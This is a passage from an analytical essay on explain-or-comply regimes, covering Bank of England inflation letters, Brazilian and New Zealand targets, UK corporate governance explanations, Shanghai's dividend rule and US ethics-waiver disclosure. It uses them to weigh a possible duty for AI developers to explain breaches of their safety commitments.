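The letters cluster partly because of the rules. Inflation tends to stay high or low for a year or more, so the three-month rule turns each long miss into a series of letters, and the governor has written few isolated ones. The Bank of England published the latest exchange in September 2026, after August inflation of 3.1%. The Office for National Statistics' *Consumer price inflation, UK* (2026) schedules November's figure for 16 December, and another letter will be due that month if the figure is still above 3%. It very probably will be, since October's was 3.6% and the Bank expects further rises.

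Bean's estimate was too high for the period as a whole, since inflation has been outside the margin in about a third of months since 1997. But over the past five years the share has been well over half, so numbers that looked absurd in 2006 looked quite reasonable in 2023. Anyone who designs a duty to explain should expect to be similarly wrong about how often it will apply, and the rules have to work whether breaches are rare and embarrassing or routine.

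### Brazil and New Zealand

Financial News also reports that the Bank described the open letter procedure as relatively uncommon internationally. Brazil has had one almost as long as the UK. A 1999 decree required the central bank's president to write to the finance minister if inflation ended a calendar year outside a band around the target. The letter had to describe the causes in detail and set out the measures that would bring inflation back within the band and how long they would take to work.

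Brazilian inflation missed the band in eight years under that rule. In 2017 it missed by 0.05 percentage points, at 2.95% against a lower limit of 3%. The central bank had to explain publicly why prices had risen too slowly, which it attributed mainly to cheap food after a record harvest. A fixed threshold will always produce a few letters about misses this small, and they do little harm.

Under a rule in force since January 2025, Brazil's central bank must write a letter when inflation has been more than 1.5 points above or below its 3% target for six months in a row. In its first letter under this rule, in July 2025, the bank forecast that inflation would fall from 5.35% to below 4.5% by the end of March 2026. Compared with the British rule, this one filters out brief spikes but delays the first explanation by several months.

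Britain and Brazil differ in when the central bank must write again. A British governor writes again after three months, whatever the previous letter forecast. Brazil's central bank sets a period for inflation to return to target and must write again if inflation has not returned by then, or if the bank decides to change its measures or timetable. Because the next letter depends on the bank's own forecast, the bank has a reason to choose the date carefully, and perhaps to choose a distant one.

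New Zealand, which pioneered inflation targets, relied more on the threat of dismissal. Under its Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the finance minister and the governor signed a public agreement that set the target, and the minister could have the governor removed for inadequate performance in meeting it. The governor also had to publish regular policy statements, and later agreements required those statements to explain why inflation had gone outside the target range and what the bank would do about it.

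New Zealand's inflation rose above the 2% upper limit in the mid-1990s, but Governor Don Brash kept his job. In December 1996 a new coalition government agreed a wider range with him, from 0% to 3%. The coalition had its own reasons for wanting a looser target, but the sequence resembles some AI developers' revisions, which loosened a standard soon after it was missed. In New Zealand, however, the government had to agree to the change, and both sides signed it publicly.

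The threat of dismissal may well have made Brash work harder to meet the target, but it is hard to tell. Perhaps no minister wants to use so severe a penalty for a small miss, and everyone involved knows this. Brazil has had a milder version since 2021, under which the president can dismiss the head of the central bank for repeated poor performance, but only if the Senate agrees. The British letter carries no formal threat, which makes it easy to use every time.

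### Have the letters helped?

HM Treasury believes that the letters provide "a formal mechanism of transparency and accountability". They clearly provide some transparency, but the figures people usually cite cannot show whether the letters have also led to lower inflation, steadier expectations or greater trust.

The most favourable figures come from the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). Inflation has averaged 2.5% since the Bank became independent, compared with 7.3% between 1967 and 1997. But the letters were a small part of the changes that came with independence. A committee of specialists replaced the Chancellor in setting interest rates, the government gave it a single numerical target, and the committee began to publish its minutes and votes.

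The timing is also a reason not to give the letters much of the credit. Inflation was steadiest in the first ten years, when there were no letters. The prospect of the governor having to write the first one may have kept the committee alert, but inflation was also low in many other rich countries, most of which had no such duty. The Lords committee heard that globalisation had helped to keep prices down, although most of its witnesses thought independence had also been a significant factor.

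The effect of a single letter is hard to isolate because other news comes out at the same time. Since 2013 each letter has been published with the committee's minutes, and often on the same day as an interest rate decision and new forecasts. If bond prices move that morning, nobody can say how much of the movement is due to the letter. Before 2013 the letters appeared with surprising inflation figures, which move markets by themselves. Letters can also repeat information that is already public. Bailey's September 2025 letter took its main forecast from a report the Bank had published in August, so investors already knew most of its content.

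A convincing test of whether the letters help would need letters published separately from other policy news, or a country that introduced them without otherwise changing its monetary policy. Household surveys can't easily replace such a test, because people base their inflation expectations partly on food and fuel prices, and few are likely to read a letter from the governor to the Chancellor.

#### Public confidence fell while the letters continued

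The record on trust is discouraging. A regular survey for the Bank measures public satisfaction with how it sets interest rates to control inflation. The Lords committee reports that net satisfaction, the share of people satisfied minus the share dissatisfied, was above +50 in the best years of the early 2000s and about +30 before the pandemic. It fell quickly from May 2021 and reached -21 in August 2023, the lowest in the survey's history.

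Bailey wrote letters throughout the last two years of that fall in confidence, and they evidently did not prevent it. But this is weak evidence against the letters, because inflation had recently been at its highest for some 40 years and people were angry about their bills. Confidence might have fallen as far, or further, without the letters. Still, the survey suggests that regular explanations cannot do much to protect an institution's reputation when the results are bad enough.

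The Lords committee also worried about a "democratic deficit", because Parliament's scrutiny had not grown along with the Bank's powers, and it recommended a full parliamentary review every five years. The committee strongly supported the Bank's independence, but after more than 25 years of the open letter system it still thought that nobody held the Bank properly to account.

### Outside shocks and the Bank's own mistakes

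The obvious complaint about the letters is that they have become routine and that the Bank always blames something beyond its control. The three recent letters fit this description fairly well. Bailey blamed world food prices, regulated bills, taxes, past wage growth and a war. He sometimes admitted that a forecast had been wrong, as when he reported that food price inflation was 0.8 points lower than the Bank had expected. He did not suggest in any of the three letters that the committee had set interest rates too low.

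The defence is that the letters are meant for such misses. The remit recognises that shocks will move inflation away from target, and it allows the committee to tolerate a temporary miss if a rapid correction would cause "undesirable volatility in output". Raising British interest rates does not increase the supply of oil, so when a war pushes up energy prices, a sensible committee may let inflation rise for a while and make sure that the increase does not spread to wages and other prices. The governor must then say that this was a choice and justify it. If letters were due only when the Bank was at fault, the parties would first have to argue about fault, and the governor would have a strong incentive to deny it.

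I find this defence mostly persuasive. Because the trigger carries no blame, successive governors have written about 40 letters without a dispute over whether each was due, and none has had to claim that the target was ambiguous. The complaint that the letters have become routine is also weaker than it looks, since a regular letter with new figures is more useful than an occasional dramatic one.

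But the letters work much less well when the bank is only partly to blame for a miss. The Lords committee judged that this was the case after 2021. It accepted that the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused part of the inflation, but concluded that high inflation had persisted partly because of errors in monetary policy, including too much reliance on inadequate forecasting models. Central bankers had concentrated on supply shocks and treated the rise in prices as temporary. Some witnesses thought the Bank had paid too little attention to rapid growth in the money supply, and the committee heard that decision-makers had been too alike in their views.

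A governor who shares that mistaken view will repeat it in the letter. If the committee sincerely believes that a shock is temporary, the governor will blame the shock and forecast a quick recovery, and the letter will read much like one about a miss that really was blameless. The Chancellor has no independent forecast in the exchange to help tell the two apart, and is reluctant to argue anyway.

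The Bank eventually faced this problem through other means. It asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Financial News reports that he made 12 recommendations and that the Bank has accepted them all. It adds that, according to the Bank, the review found its forecasts about as good as those of other central banks and of private forecasters in the UK. This is only a partial defence if they all made the same mistake. In January 2026 the Bank published its first Forecast Evaluation Report.

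The letters never required that kind of evaluation. A governor must explain the current miss and forecast the return to target, but does not have to explain what the previous letter got wrong. Bailey did some of this voluntarily in December 2025 and April 2026, when he compared the latest inflation figures with earlier forecasts. A rule could make the comparison compulsory by requiring each new letter to open with the last one's forecast, the actual outcome and the reason for the difference, which would add a paragraph or two.

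## How does comply or explain work, and how good are the explanations?

Under "comply or explain", hundreds of listed companies in the UK report every year on whether they follow a governance code, and they must explain any departure from it. Unlike the Bank of England's few open letters, these explanations are numerous enough for researchers to count how many are poor. In most studies, fewer than half of the explanations gave a reason specific enough for an outsider to judge. Some companies have also claimed to follow the whole code when they did not.

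### Who writes the code and who judges the answers

A committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury published the original code in 1992. According to *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009), the London Stock Exchange and the FRC had set up the committee, and the code was a response to scandals at Maxwell, the bank BCCI and other companies. One of its rules for boards of directors was that the same person should not be both chairman, who leads the board, and chief executive, whom the board supervises.

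The committee did not want to make every company work the same way, and it expected smaller companies to struggle with some of the rules. It therefore allowed companies to depart from the code provided that they "identify and give reasons for any areas of non-compliance". In the FRC's *Comply or Explain* (2012), a collection of anniversary essays, the governance scholar Marco Becht writes that every EU member state and more than 60 other countries had by then copied or adapted the Cadbury Code.

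The FRC writes the current version of the code, which has broad principles that all companies must apply and more specific provisions from which they may depart. A separate rule requires listed companies to report on their compliance. According to the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021), the rule at the time required a company to state in its annual report whether it had followed every relevant provision throughout the year. If it had not, it had to list the provisions it had not followed, the period and its reasons.

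The rule sets no standard for how good the reasons must be. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'?* (2012) gives the example of a company that combines the roles of chairman and chief executive because its board thinks this is right for the company. The FRC conceded that this would be a reason "in a technical sense", although the code calls for more.

Shareholders are supposed to decide whether a reason is good enough. They own the company, so a badly run board costs them money, and they can question the directors, vote against them or sell their shares. In 2011 the European Commission suggested that regulators should decide whether explanations were complete. The FRC objected that explanations are for shareholders, and that a regulator should support shareholders rather than replace them. Whether shareholders really do this is a separate question.

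AI developers, by contrast, write their own frameworks. They can revise a promise instead of publicly departing from it, as several did in 2025, while a listed company that dislikes a provision of the code can't delete it and has to depart from it in public. A shared code also lets researchers check hundreds of companies against the same provision, which they can't do when every developer has promised something different.

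A listed company also has less to admit than an AI developer. The 2006 edition of the code stated that departures "should not be automatically treated as breaches". A company that departs from the code and explains why is still following the system, whereas a developer that skips a promised test has broken its word. Listed companies should therefore find it easier to write honest explanations, so the poor quality of those explanations is more worrying for anyone who wants AI developers to have a duty to explain.

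### A good explanation and a poor one

The 1998 version of the code asked each board to name a senior independent director, someone other than the chairman to whom people could take concerns. Neither Reuters nor the industrial group BBA had one at first. Reuters explained in 1999 that it considered the appointment unnecessary at present. BBA wrote in 1998 that three non-executive directors (directors outside management) had joined in the previous 12 months, and that the board should have time to settle before choosing one.

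Any company could have published Reuters's answer. BBA's answer gives facts that a shareholder can check and a reason that is clearly temporary, so the shareholder can ask again next year. It would have been better with a date for the decision.

Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno used these two cases in *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005) to illustrate how they graded explanations. They checked the annual reports of 245 large non-financial British companies, from the end of 1998 to June 2004, against eight provisions. This gave them 10,288 combinations of company, year and provision. The companies complied in 84.7% of these and departed from the provision in the other 1,576.

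The researchers sorted the departures into those with no explanation, those with a general one like Reuters's, and those with a specific one like BBA's. A specific explanation had to contain checkable facts about the company's own circumstances. They did not assess whether the reason made business sense, so they acknowledge that their count of good explanations is generous.

Even so, companies gave a specific explanation for only about two in ten departures. They gave none for another 17%, although the rules required one, and general explanations for the rest. The results varied by provision. More than 40% of the explanations for not having a senior independent director were specific, compared with 14% of those about the committee that nominates new directors. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), the published version of the research, again reports frequent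 use of standard explanations.

Companies rarely improved a poor explanation, and most repeated it year after year until they started to comply. Average quality rose after 2001, but apparently because the companies with the worst explanations were the quickest to comply, so their explanations no longer counted towards the average.

The companies that had complied and then stopped are the closest match for an AI developer that breaches or weakens a commitment. Most gave no explanation. In the whole sample, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found just one company that stopped complying and gave a specific reason that was not purely temporary, such as the sudden departure of a chief executive. They suggest that such companies either had no good reason for stopping or saw no need to publish one because shareholders were not paying attention.

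### Reasons in the UK and Germany

A general explanation can be poor in several ways, and Seidl and colleagues tried to separate them. They studied statements published in 2006 by the 130 largest listed companies in the UK and the 130 companies in Germany's main share indices. Three companies had no usable statement, which left 257 companies and 708 departures. Two of the researchers independently coded 50 passages and compared their results. They then revised the categories and coded another hundred passages before doing the rest.

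The table groups their categories. The percentages are shares of all responses, and some companies gave more than one response for the same departure.

| Response to a departure | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it without a reason | 15% | 39% |
| Described what the company does instead, without a reason | 17% | 8% |
| Gave an "empty" reason | 9% | 9% |
| Objected to the provision itself | 7% | 19% |
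| Cited circumstances such as size, structure, a recent listing or a temporary vacancy | 52% | 22% |
| Cited legal or practical problems, or was unclear | 1% | 3% |

An empty reason looks like an explanation but has no content. For example, the German photo company CeWe Color said it departed from a provision because it wanted to keep its existing practice. About 41% of the British responses and 55% of the German ones did not justify the departure, counting both empty reasons and the two kinds of response that gave no reason.

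British listing rules required companies to give reasons for departing from their code, whereas German law at the time required them only to declare departures, although the German code recommended an explanation. This probably accounts for part of the gap in the first row. Other differences may also have contributed, since the German code was only four years old, many of the German companies were much smaller, and many had a dominant shareholder who could ask the board in private. The British figure is also a little discouraging, because 15% of responses gave no reason even though the rules required one.

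The most common British explanation, at 24%, was a temporary circumstance particular to the company, such as a board having too few independent members after a director left for health reasons. These explanations are easy to write because nobody has to defend a decision, but some departures from the code are innocent and short.

Objections to the provision itself were most common among the largest companies. Fresenius, a German healthcare group, argued that publishing each manager's pay would make it harder to vary pay by performance and responsibility. Companies were meant to depart from the code only when a rule did not fit their situation, not because they disagreed with it. Yet these objections can be useful. For years, British companies kept their chairmen on the committee that sets executives' pay, against the code's recommendation, and the code eventually changed to allow this.

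That kind of feedback works because the company has to persuade someone outside it that its objection is sound. An AI developer that objected to a provision in its own framework could just rewrite the provision.

### Better presented but no more specific

In *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, Shrives and Brennan (2015) assessed 646 explanations on seven characteristics, covering more aspects of quality than the earlier studies. The explanations came from companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest listed British companies, in 2004/5 and 2011/12. The share of companies that disclosed at least one departure fell from 75% to 47% between the two periods.

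| Characteristic | Measure | 2004/5 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Companies that put explanations at the start of the governance report | 54% | 63% |
| Comprehensiveness | Companies that named the provision and described the departure together | 36% | 58% |
| Copying | Overlap with other companies' explanations, on one provision | Little found across both periods | |
| Length | Average number of words | 74 | 87 |
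| Complexity | Average readability score (60 or more is standard English) | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| Specificity | Explanations with reasons specific to the company | 45% | 40% |
| Attestation | Auditors who raised a concern | None | None |

To look for copying, researchers ran 32 explanations of why one person was both chairman and chief executive through the plagiarism software that universities use. Explanations resembled those of other companies mostly because both had borrowed words from the code. More than a third also matched student essays, apparently because the students had quoted the companies.

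Companies had become better at showing readers where they departed from the code, but not at explaining why. The overall fall in specific explanations came from the smaller companies. Among the 100 largest, the share of explanations that were specific rose from 39% to 51%, though this change was not statistically significant. Among the next 250, it fell from 47% to 35%, a statistically significant change. In both periods, more than a quarter of explanations were missing or inadequate. A common fault was reporting that the company had complied by the end of the year without saying why it had not complied earlier.

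Some of the seven measures are weak evidence of quality, since a company can write 150 words at the front of its report and still explain nothing. Specificity is much closer to what a shareholder needs. Shrives and Brennan included length because explanations tend to be very brief, and their pilot study suggested that fewer than 30 words could not adequately describe the circumstances of a departure. They admit that their categories for length are somewhat arbitrary.

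No auditor raised a concern in either period. Auditors only had to check whether companies had properly disclosed compliance with nine of the provisions, and did not have to assess the reasons companies gave. In several cases they referred to an out-of-date version of the code, which suggests that the review had become a formality.

Companies with more to explain may give less informative explanations. Shrives and Brennan summarise a study by Hooghiemstra of Dutch listed companies from 2005 to 2009, which found that explanations were less informative at companies with weaker boards, more debt and fewer financial analysts following them.

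#### The European Commission's study

The problem extended beyond the UK. In September 2009 the European Commission released a study of how member states monitored and enforced their governance codes, according to Sturm's *Corporate Governance in the EU and U.S.* (2016). The sample was 270 listed companies in 18 countries, according to Guberna's *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*. The team, led by RiskMetrics' shareholder-voting service, examined 1,141 explanations and judged only 39% "sufficiently informative" (Board Agenda, 2011). Companies in France, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK did best.

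The European Commission's *The EU corporate governance framework* (2011) concluded that most explanations were unsatisfactory and that many member states did not monitor their codes well enough. Three years later the Commission adopted a formal but non-binding text, *On the quality of corporate governance reporting* (2014). According to Klaus (2015), it asks companies to explain how they have departed from each recommendation and why. British listing rules had long required companies to give reasons, and the British results show that such a requirement is not enough by itself to produce satisfactory explanations.

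### The FRC tries to raise the standard

The Commission's criticism worried the FRC, which wanted to keep comply or explain and avoid stricter European rules. In December 2011, the FRC brought companies and large investors together to discuss what an explanation should contain. It had informally reviewed about 60 annual reports and found that explanations were "sometimes rather perfunctory".

The participants proposed that a company should give the background, make a convincing case for what it is doing instead, and describe how it is dealing with any extra risk. It should also say whether the departure is temporary and, if so, when it will end. The FRC published these points in February 2012 and amended the code that year to cover explanations in more detail.

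The FRC was fairly optimistic at this stage. It cited a survey by the accountants Grant Thornton in which two thirds of the companies that departed from the code explained why in meaningful detail, and all of them gave some explanation. Shrives and Brennan were much less impressed with explanations from about the same time. The findings differ partly because Grant Thornton graded whole companies while Shrives and Brennan graded individual explanations, but such figures also depend a lot on who is grading.

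In 2015 the FRC's chairman, Sir Win Bischoff, announced closer scrutiny of explanations. He also cited a figure showing that 94% of companies had followed all, or all but one or two, of the provisions in 2014 (Hinks (2015), in *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’*).

#### A hundred companies in 2020

The FRC's 2020 review cast doubt on figures like that. It found 74 departures from the code in a random sample of 100 companies. Only four of the explanations were high quality. Most were inadequate, and one company gave no explanation.

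The review also found companies that had departed from the code without acknowledging it, including some that claimed full compliance. For instance, the code says a chair should not stay on the board for more than nine years. Some companies exceeded this limit without admitting it, and one of them had a chair who had been on the board for over 20 years. A chair's time on the board is easy to check, so there was little room for interpretation.

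Undisclosed departures make most of the statistics in this field less reliable. Shrives and Brennan, for example, left out companies that claimed full compliance, some of which may have had the most to explain. Rising compliance rates may partly reflect companies getting better at claiming to comply.

Companies in the FRC's sample departed most often from Provision 9, under which a chair should be independent when appointed. Sixteen said they had not followed it, and none gave a satisfactory explanation. One reported only that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair continued to lead the board effectively. Reuters had given a similar answer in 1999, asserting that the board was content.

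Another long-standing problem was explanations that gave no date for compliance. A new provision required companies to bring all their executives' pensions into line with those of other staff. Most of the companies had not yet done so, and many did not say when or whether they would.

The FRC found four good explanations out of 74, but this does not prove that quality had fallen since the earlier studies. The FRC was looking for insight into a company's approach to governance, which is a higher standard than a few checkable facts. Still, after eight years of guidance, it might have expected to find more.

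#### The guidance of March 2026

The FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) is the latest attempt. It keeps the five criteria from 2021, which build on those of 2012. A good explanation should:

- name the provision and describe the circumstances that led to the departure
- set out what the company is doing instead and give a convincing reason for it
- consider the risks and describe what the company is doing to reduce them
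- say whether the company intends to comply, and when
- be persuasive and in plain language, with enough detail for a reader to judge it

Most of this list could carry over with little change to a duty to explain for AI developers. The fourth point is already close to a remediation plan.

The FRC illustrates the list with an explanation from Rolls-Royce, which had departed from a provision about the committee that sets executives' pay. According to the FRC's notes, the company gave the background and a clear timescale, explained why its alternative was effective, and described how it was reducing the risks.

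The FRC's new guidance is softer than the old. In 2021 the FRC left companies some judgement about how far to address each criterion but added, "we expect companies to address all the criteria". In 2026 it called the criteria "a helpful checklist" and let companies decide how much attention each one needs. It also dropped an instruction to explain an indefinite departure afresh each year and a warning that shareholder support is no substitute for a full explanation.

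The FRC still reports that several companies claimed full compliance without disclosing a clear departure, and that explanations about Provision 9 are often vague. It's hard to tell from the document whether anything has improved since 2020, because it gives no new count of good and bad explanations. Its three vague examples on Provision 9 are lightly edited from the 2021 guidance, which also contains the same Rolls-Royce explanation.

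### Why companies prefer to claim that they comply

The simplest reason to comply is that it takes less writing. Becht points out that a company that follows the whole code can say so in one sentence, while a major company with unusual arrangements may need more than a hundred pages. He also thinks the embarrassment of having to explain a departure has pushed companies to conform.

At the FRC's meetings in 2011, some companies said they worried about hostile press coverage and lawsuits, especially if they also had shares listed in the United States. AI developers would have stronger reasons to worry, because an honest account of a breach could help California's Attorney General prove a violation of SB 53.

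The FRC has spent years trying to remove the stigma of departing from its code. It now tells companies that an explanation is better evidence of good governance than "tick box compliance", and it asks shareholders and the firms that advise them on voting to view departures more favourably. It isn't clear that this has worked. In Belgium, which has a similar system, Guberna's *About the monitoring studies* reports that companies still rarely used the option to explain in 2023.

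Some critics would change the rule itself. Becht suggests dropping "comply" and requiring every company to explain its arrangements, so that explaining would no longer single a company out. *From principles to prosperity*, an essay for the UK's Institute of Directors, similarly proposes "apply and explain". Its author once strongly supported comply or explain but now considers it outdated. Under either proposal, a company could no longer avoid explaining by claiming to comply, but it could still write a vague explanation.

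Shrives and Brennan suggest a more modest change. A company would list its departures in a table at the front of its governance report, with columns for the provision, the reason, how the alternative still achieves good governance, and whether the company intends to comply later. An auditor or the FRC would check that every column was filled in, and shareholders would still judge the reasons. This division of labour seems sensible, because noticing a missing entry takes no special expertise. But the check would also have to cover companies that claim full compliance. Otherwise, those with undisclosed departures would leave the table out.

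## Do published explanations change what investors and companies do?

British companies follow their governance code far more closely than they did in the 1990s, but it is hard to show that having to explain departures from it made them better run. Investors notice whether a company complies but seem to give little attention to its reasons when it doesn't. The clearest responses come from other countries. A stock exchange in China changed companies' behaviour partly by questioning those that chose to explain rather than comply, and American companies that admit to weak financial controls tend to replace directors and executives. But another American rule, on waivers of ethics codes, has produced hardly any disclosures.

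### Why more British companies comply

The share of large British companies that followed all eight provisions studied rose from 10% in 1998 to 55% in 2004, according to Arcot's thesis, *Essays in Corporate Finance* (2007). Arcot wrote the relevant chapters with Valentina Bruno, using the same 245 companies and eight provisions as their work with Faure-Grimaud on poor explanations.

The thesis contains evidence both for the view of comply or explain's supporters, that companies dropped habits they could not defend, and for the sceptics' view, that companies adopted whatever attracted the fewest questions.

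The code recommended that directors' contracts have a notice period of no more than a year, since a long one makes it expensive to dismiss a failing director. At some point, 42 companies said they needed longer contracts to attract or keep good managers. Only three kept that explanation, while 22 later complied, nine said that newly hired directors would have shorter contracts, and eight changed their explanation. If long contracts had been essential, more companies would surely have defended them. So the duty to explain probably got rid of some bad excuses, although a few companies may have given up a useful arrangement to avoid an argument.

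Pearson, the publisher, acknowledged the pressure in its 2002 annual report. It said it had been satisfied without a senior independent director because shareholders could already take concerns to the chairman. It did not say that it had changed its mind, but it would now appoint one anyway, "recognising the appetite to formalise these processes".

Other companies complied mainly on paper. In 2000, British American Tobacco said that two of its non-executive directors were not independent for all purposes, because of the shareholders they represented. It then counted all its non-executives as independent for the committee that sets executives' pay. *Comply or explain? Investor protection through Corporate Governance Codes* found that Italian listed companies also complied much less than they declared.

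Investors may encourage this. *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*, a note on the 2026 guidance by the law firm HSF Kramer, mentions a concern that some investors prefer full compliance to arrangements that suit the individual company.

### Are companies with good reasons more profitable?

Arcot and Bruno also tested whether good explanations go with good performance. A company earned five points for each provision it either followed or departed from with a detailed reason specific to its circumstances. Vaguer reasons earned fewer points, and giving no reason earned none. They compared each company's total with its return on assets (operating profit as a share of total assets) in the following year. They subtracted the industry median from that return and allowed for differences in size, debt and growth.

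Full compliance made no detectable difference to later profitability, but higher total scores were associated with higher profits. The best performers were companies that had departed from the code and explained every departure in detail, with a return on assets 2.6 percentage points higher than that of all the others. This is a large gap, since the average company in the sample beat its industry by 4.9 points. Companies with at least one missing or uninformative explanation were 1.3 points below the rest.

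This is some of the best evidence that explanations contain useful information, but it depends on very few companies. Only 55 of the 1,282 annual reports in the analysis gave detailed reasons for every departure. The gap between the companies in that group and others that had departed from the code was not statistically significant. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in eight even if the two groups were the same.

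Companies that moved to full compliance during the period did worse than those that had always complied, even after the move. They may have adopted rules that did not suit them, or they may already have been in trouble and complied to placate their shareholders.

#### What else could produce the correlation

Able managers probably make a company more profitable and also write better governance reports. In that case the explanations and the profits have the same cause, and forcing a badly run company to write more would not make it profitable. Arcot and Bruno found that past profits did not predict later governance scores, but they concede that companies might still change their governance because they expect bad results.

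Ownership may also account for the performance of companies that depart from the code. *Corporate Governance and Ownership* (Arcot and Bruno, 2018) found that companies with a dominant shareholder were more likely to depart from the code but did not perform worse. Such a shareholder has the means and the motive to watch the managers directly, so rules that strengthen the board add less. A researcher who ignored ownership might wrongly attribute these companies' performance to their explanations.

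A Danish study shows how much a simple correlation can mislead. In *Firm Performance and Comply or Explain Disclosure in Corporate Governance*, Rose (2016) scored 155 listed companies on 71 recommendations. A company earned a point for complying or giving a reasonable explanation, and nothing if it explained poorly or claimed to comply when its practice showed otherwise. Rose did not penalise claims that outsiders could not check. The median score was 66. For each extra point, return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) was 1.3 percentage points higher, and return on assets was also higher, but by less.

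These numbers are hard to believe as cause and effect. If they were, a company that went from the median to full marks would add 6.5 points to its return on equity, partly through steps such as publishing the number of board meetings. More likely, companies with competent head offices both fill in their governance reports carefully and run their businesses well. Rose acknowledges that good results might lead to better disclosure rather than the reverse.

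The detailed results are also inconsistent. Scores on pay correlated only with return on equity, scores on board composition only with return on assets, and scores on risk management with neither. The study cannot isolate the effect of explaining, because companies earned the same point for a good explanation as for compliance.

Rose's data are more useful for judging whether companies reported their compliance honestly. About 32% of the companies claimed to disclose how many board meetings they had held but did not give the number. Similarly, 30% claimed to follow a recommendation that boards specify each year the skills they need and post the list online, but did not. Anyone could have discovered these false claims by checking online, so it seems few people checked. The Copenhagen exchange contacted companies with very low compliance and encouraged them to improve, but it had not imposed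 any official sanctions.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime* links better governance under such a system to higher company value. *Real effects of the German Corporate Governance Code*, a thesis, suggests that high-quality disclosure may be associated with worse performance among large German companies. If explanations had a strong, general effect on profits, the results would probably be more consistent.

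### What investors pay attention to

Comply or explain depends on shareholders reading companies' reasons and acting on them. MacNeil and Li (2006) examined British companies that departed from the code year after year. According to Rose's summary of their findings, investors' tolerance of these departures was linked to some extent to strong share prices.

Governance rules exist partly to prevent problems that outsiders can't yet see, and a company's share price can stay high until such a problem comes out. A fund manager with hundreds of holdings may still be tempted to rely on a rising share price, because it takes a second to check and seems to show that the board knows what it is doing. Successful companies can therefore depart from the code with less trouble, which makes the studies of performance harder to interpret.

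Arcot and Bruno reached a similar conclusion from share prices between 1999 and 2005. They calculated that buying shares in companies that gave detailed reasons for every departure, and betting against companies that fully complied, would have earned 1.33% a month more than standard measures of risk could account for. If investors had valued the explanations properly when they appeared, prices would have adjusted and the strategy would have earned nothing extra. Arcot and Bruno infer that investors monitor compliance and overlook the reasons.

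They may be right, but the return is suspiciously large. It compounds to about 17% a year on a portfolio of perhaps ten companies at a time, so a few lucky shares could account for much of it.

Keay (2014) notes in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes* that shareholders also have ordinary reasons to let a poor explanation pass. A shareholder with a small stake may not think monitoring the board is worth the effort, while one with a large stake may lose money by selling it. If one shareholder's challenge succeeds, the others get most of the benefit without doing any of the work. Board Agenda, a governance magazine, says that the system depends on institutional investors speaking up and that there is ample evidence they don't.

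According to Inchley in *The FRC's annual review of UK corporate governance reporting*, ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, often bases its recommendations on how convincing a company's explanation is. Inchley works for ISS, so this is the firm's own account. If it is accurate, a board could lose votes over a poor explanation even when most shareholders have never read it.

However, shareholders do not always use a vote when they have one. Gerner-Beuerle and Kirchmaier studied binding votes on executive pay and found no evidence that shareholders assessed the structure of a pay policy as a whole or punished badly designed policies. Longer reports had not made shareholders more demanding, and the researchers doubt that the extra reporting was worth its cost.

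One of the clearer market responses comes from Spain, where Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues, as summarised by Rose, measured share prices around the days on which companies announced that they would comply with the national code. Prices rose when the announcement came with a major restructuring of the board, but an announcement alone had no effect. Investors apparently cared about a visible change in who ran the company, not a promise to follow the code. The measurement covered 20 days on each side of the announcement, long enough for other news to affect the price.

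### Shanghai: pay a dividend or face questions

A rule introduced in Shanghai in 2012 provides much stronger evidence. Profitable companies with profits available to distribute had to pay at least 30% of the year's profit as cash dividends or hold a public online conference call to explain why not. The aim was to stop controlling shareholders from using the company's cash for their own benefit at the expense of smaller investors.

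Bourveau, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *China's Successful Securities Regulation to Protect Investors*, compared companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges before and after the rule. Anything that affected all Chinese companies at the time, such as an economic slowdown, should show up on both exchanges. A change in Shanghai alone is therefore more likely to come from the rule.

About 98% of the eligible companies either paid or explained. The share that paid at least 30% rose from 32% to 75% in the first year, and the share that held a call about dividends rose from 9% to 28%. Financial dealings with related parties, such as guarantees for loans to the controlling shareholder's other businesses, fell relative to Shenzhen by 1.14% of total assets, or about 38% of their previous average.

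The decline was similar among companies that paid and companies that explained, but it seems to have had different causes. Companies that paid had less spare cash for anyone to misuse, while those that explained kept their cash but came under closer supervision. The exchange set up special teams to monitor them, and they received more supervisory letters about matters such as misuse of funds and misleading disclosures. Small investors also became more active at their shareholder meetings.

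The explanations were fairly informative. Investors pressed managers on dividend policy in about three-quarters of the calls. Companies that said they needed the money for buildings or equipment went on to spend more on them. A record of each call remained public, so investors and officials could check later whether a manager had told the truth.

The rule may also have done some harm. *The effects of a comply-or-explain dividend regulation in China* (He and Li) found that some companies reached the 30% ratio by reporting lower earnings, which raises the ratio without paying shareholders more. Companies that complied went on to issue more debt, and their accounting performance and market value declined. Both studies show that companies changed their behaviour, and their findings do not necessarily conflict, because a rule can reduce abuse by insiders and still push some companies into dividends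 they can't comfortably afford.

The effect of explaining can't be separated from the effect of the scrutiny that followed. This may not matter much to anyone designing a similar duty, since the exchange used the explanations to decide where to send its staff.

### American waivers of ethics codes

The British and Chinese rules apply to standards that someone else wrote. Two American rules require something closer to a breach notice, and one of them applies to companies' own codes.

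The directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had waived parts of its code of ethics so that its chief financial officer could profit from transactions with the company. The public learned the details only afterwards, according to FindLaw's *Corporate Ethics and Sarbanes-Oxley*. Congress responded with section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

*§ 7264. Code of ethics for senior financial officers*, in the U.S. Code, requires a listed company to say whether it has a code of ethics for those officers and, if not, why not. It also calls for "immediate disclosure" of any change to the code or waiver from it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, extended the rule to chief executives (SEC 2003).

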